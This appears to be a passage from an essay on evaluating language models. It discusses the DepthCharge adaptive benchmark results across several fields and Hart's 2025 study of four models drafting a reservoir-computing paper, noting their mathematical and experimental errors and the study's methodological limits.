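Sheppert tested five unnamed models on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. Overall accuracy varied only from 73% to 87%, while expected valid depth ranged from 3.45 to 7.55. Model A led in medicine with 7.55, and model D led in constitutional law and quantum computing. These results support testing each field separately, but some rankings are uncertain. On ancient Rome, model B led by 5.36 to 5.24, a much smaller gap than the standard error of about 0.3 that Sheppert gives for one of the scores.

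DepthCharge would not measure depth in mathematics without major changes. Its questions ask for facts, so going deeper means recalling something more obscure, while a mathematician needs the model to find an argument. Each model also receives different questions, which rules out paired comparisons. A language model marks the answers, and when three models marked a sample of 100, all three agreed on 77. Adaptive questioning might still help specialists who suspect that a proof only imitates a familiar argument. After grading the proof, they could ask the model to justify one of its steps or to say what fails without one of the assumptions.

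In *Can LLMs Write Mathematics Papers?*, Hart (2025) tested models on one task in reservoir computing and read the results closely. In this field, a fixed system transforms a signal and a program learns only how to read predictions from the system's state. Hart asked ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to write a short paper that worked out how random noise affects a linear reservoir in the long run and reproduced a published experiment with a chaotic system.

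All four models largely succeeded with the derivation. Claude also proved an equation for the size of the noise that was in neither of the supplied papers. But none stated that the underlying system must be reversible, which the argument requires and the papers assume. The larger mistakes were in the experiment. ChatGPT and Claude combined a linear reservoir with a linear prediction method, a combination that cannot capture a nonlinear system. Gemini used a different kind of reservoir. Only Grok used the neural network that the original experiment required.

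A final-answer test would have missed most of this. Hart judged the papers not far from what a human researcher would write in a few hours, and compared this with results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had found that the models of the time had a 50% success rate on software and reasoning tasks that take an expert about an hour. That result is the halfway point on a curve of success rate against task depth.

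Hart's study gives only one uncertain point on such a curve. Each model made one first attempt at one task, and a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still succeed in one such study out of four on average. The prompt gave the models a hint about the method by recommending a particular theorem as a guide to the derivation. Hart designed the task, graded the papers and knew which model had written each. Hart also points out that having co-written both of the supplied papers would be a considerable advantage over a reservoir computing expert who had not read them, and that such an expert would have a considerable advantage over a mathematician from another field. Work that takes one of these people a "few hours" could take another a few days and the third a few weeks, so a group that sorts its problems by specialists' time has to state which specialist it means.
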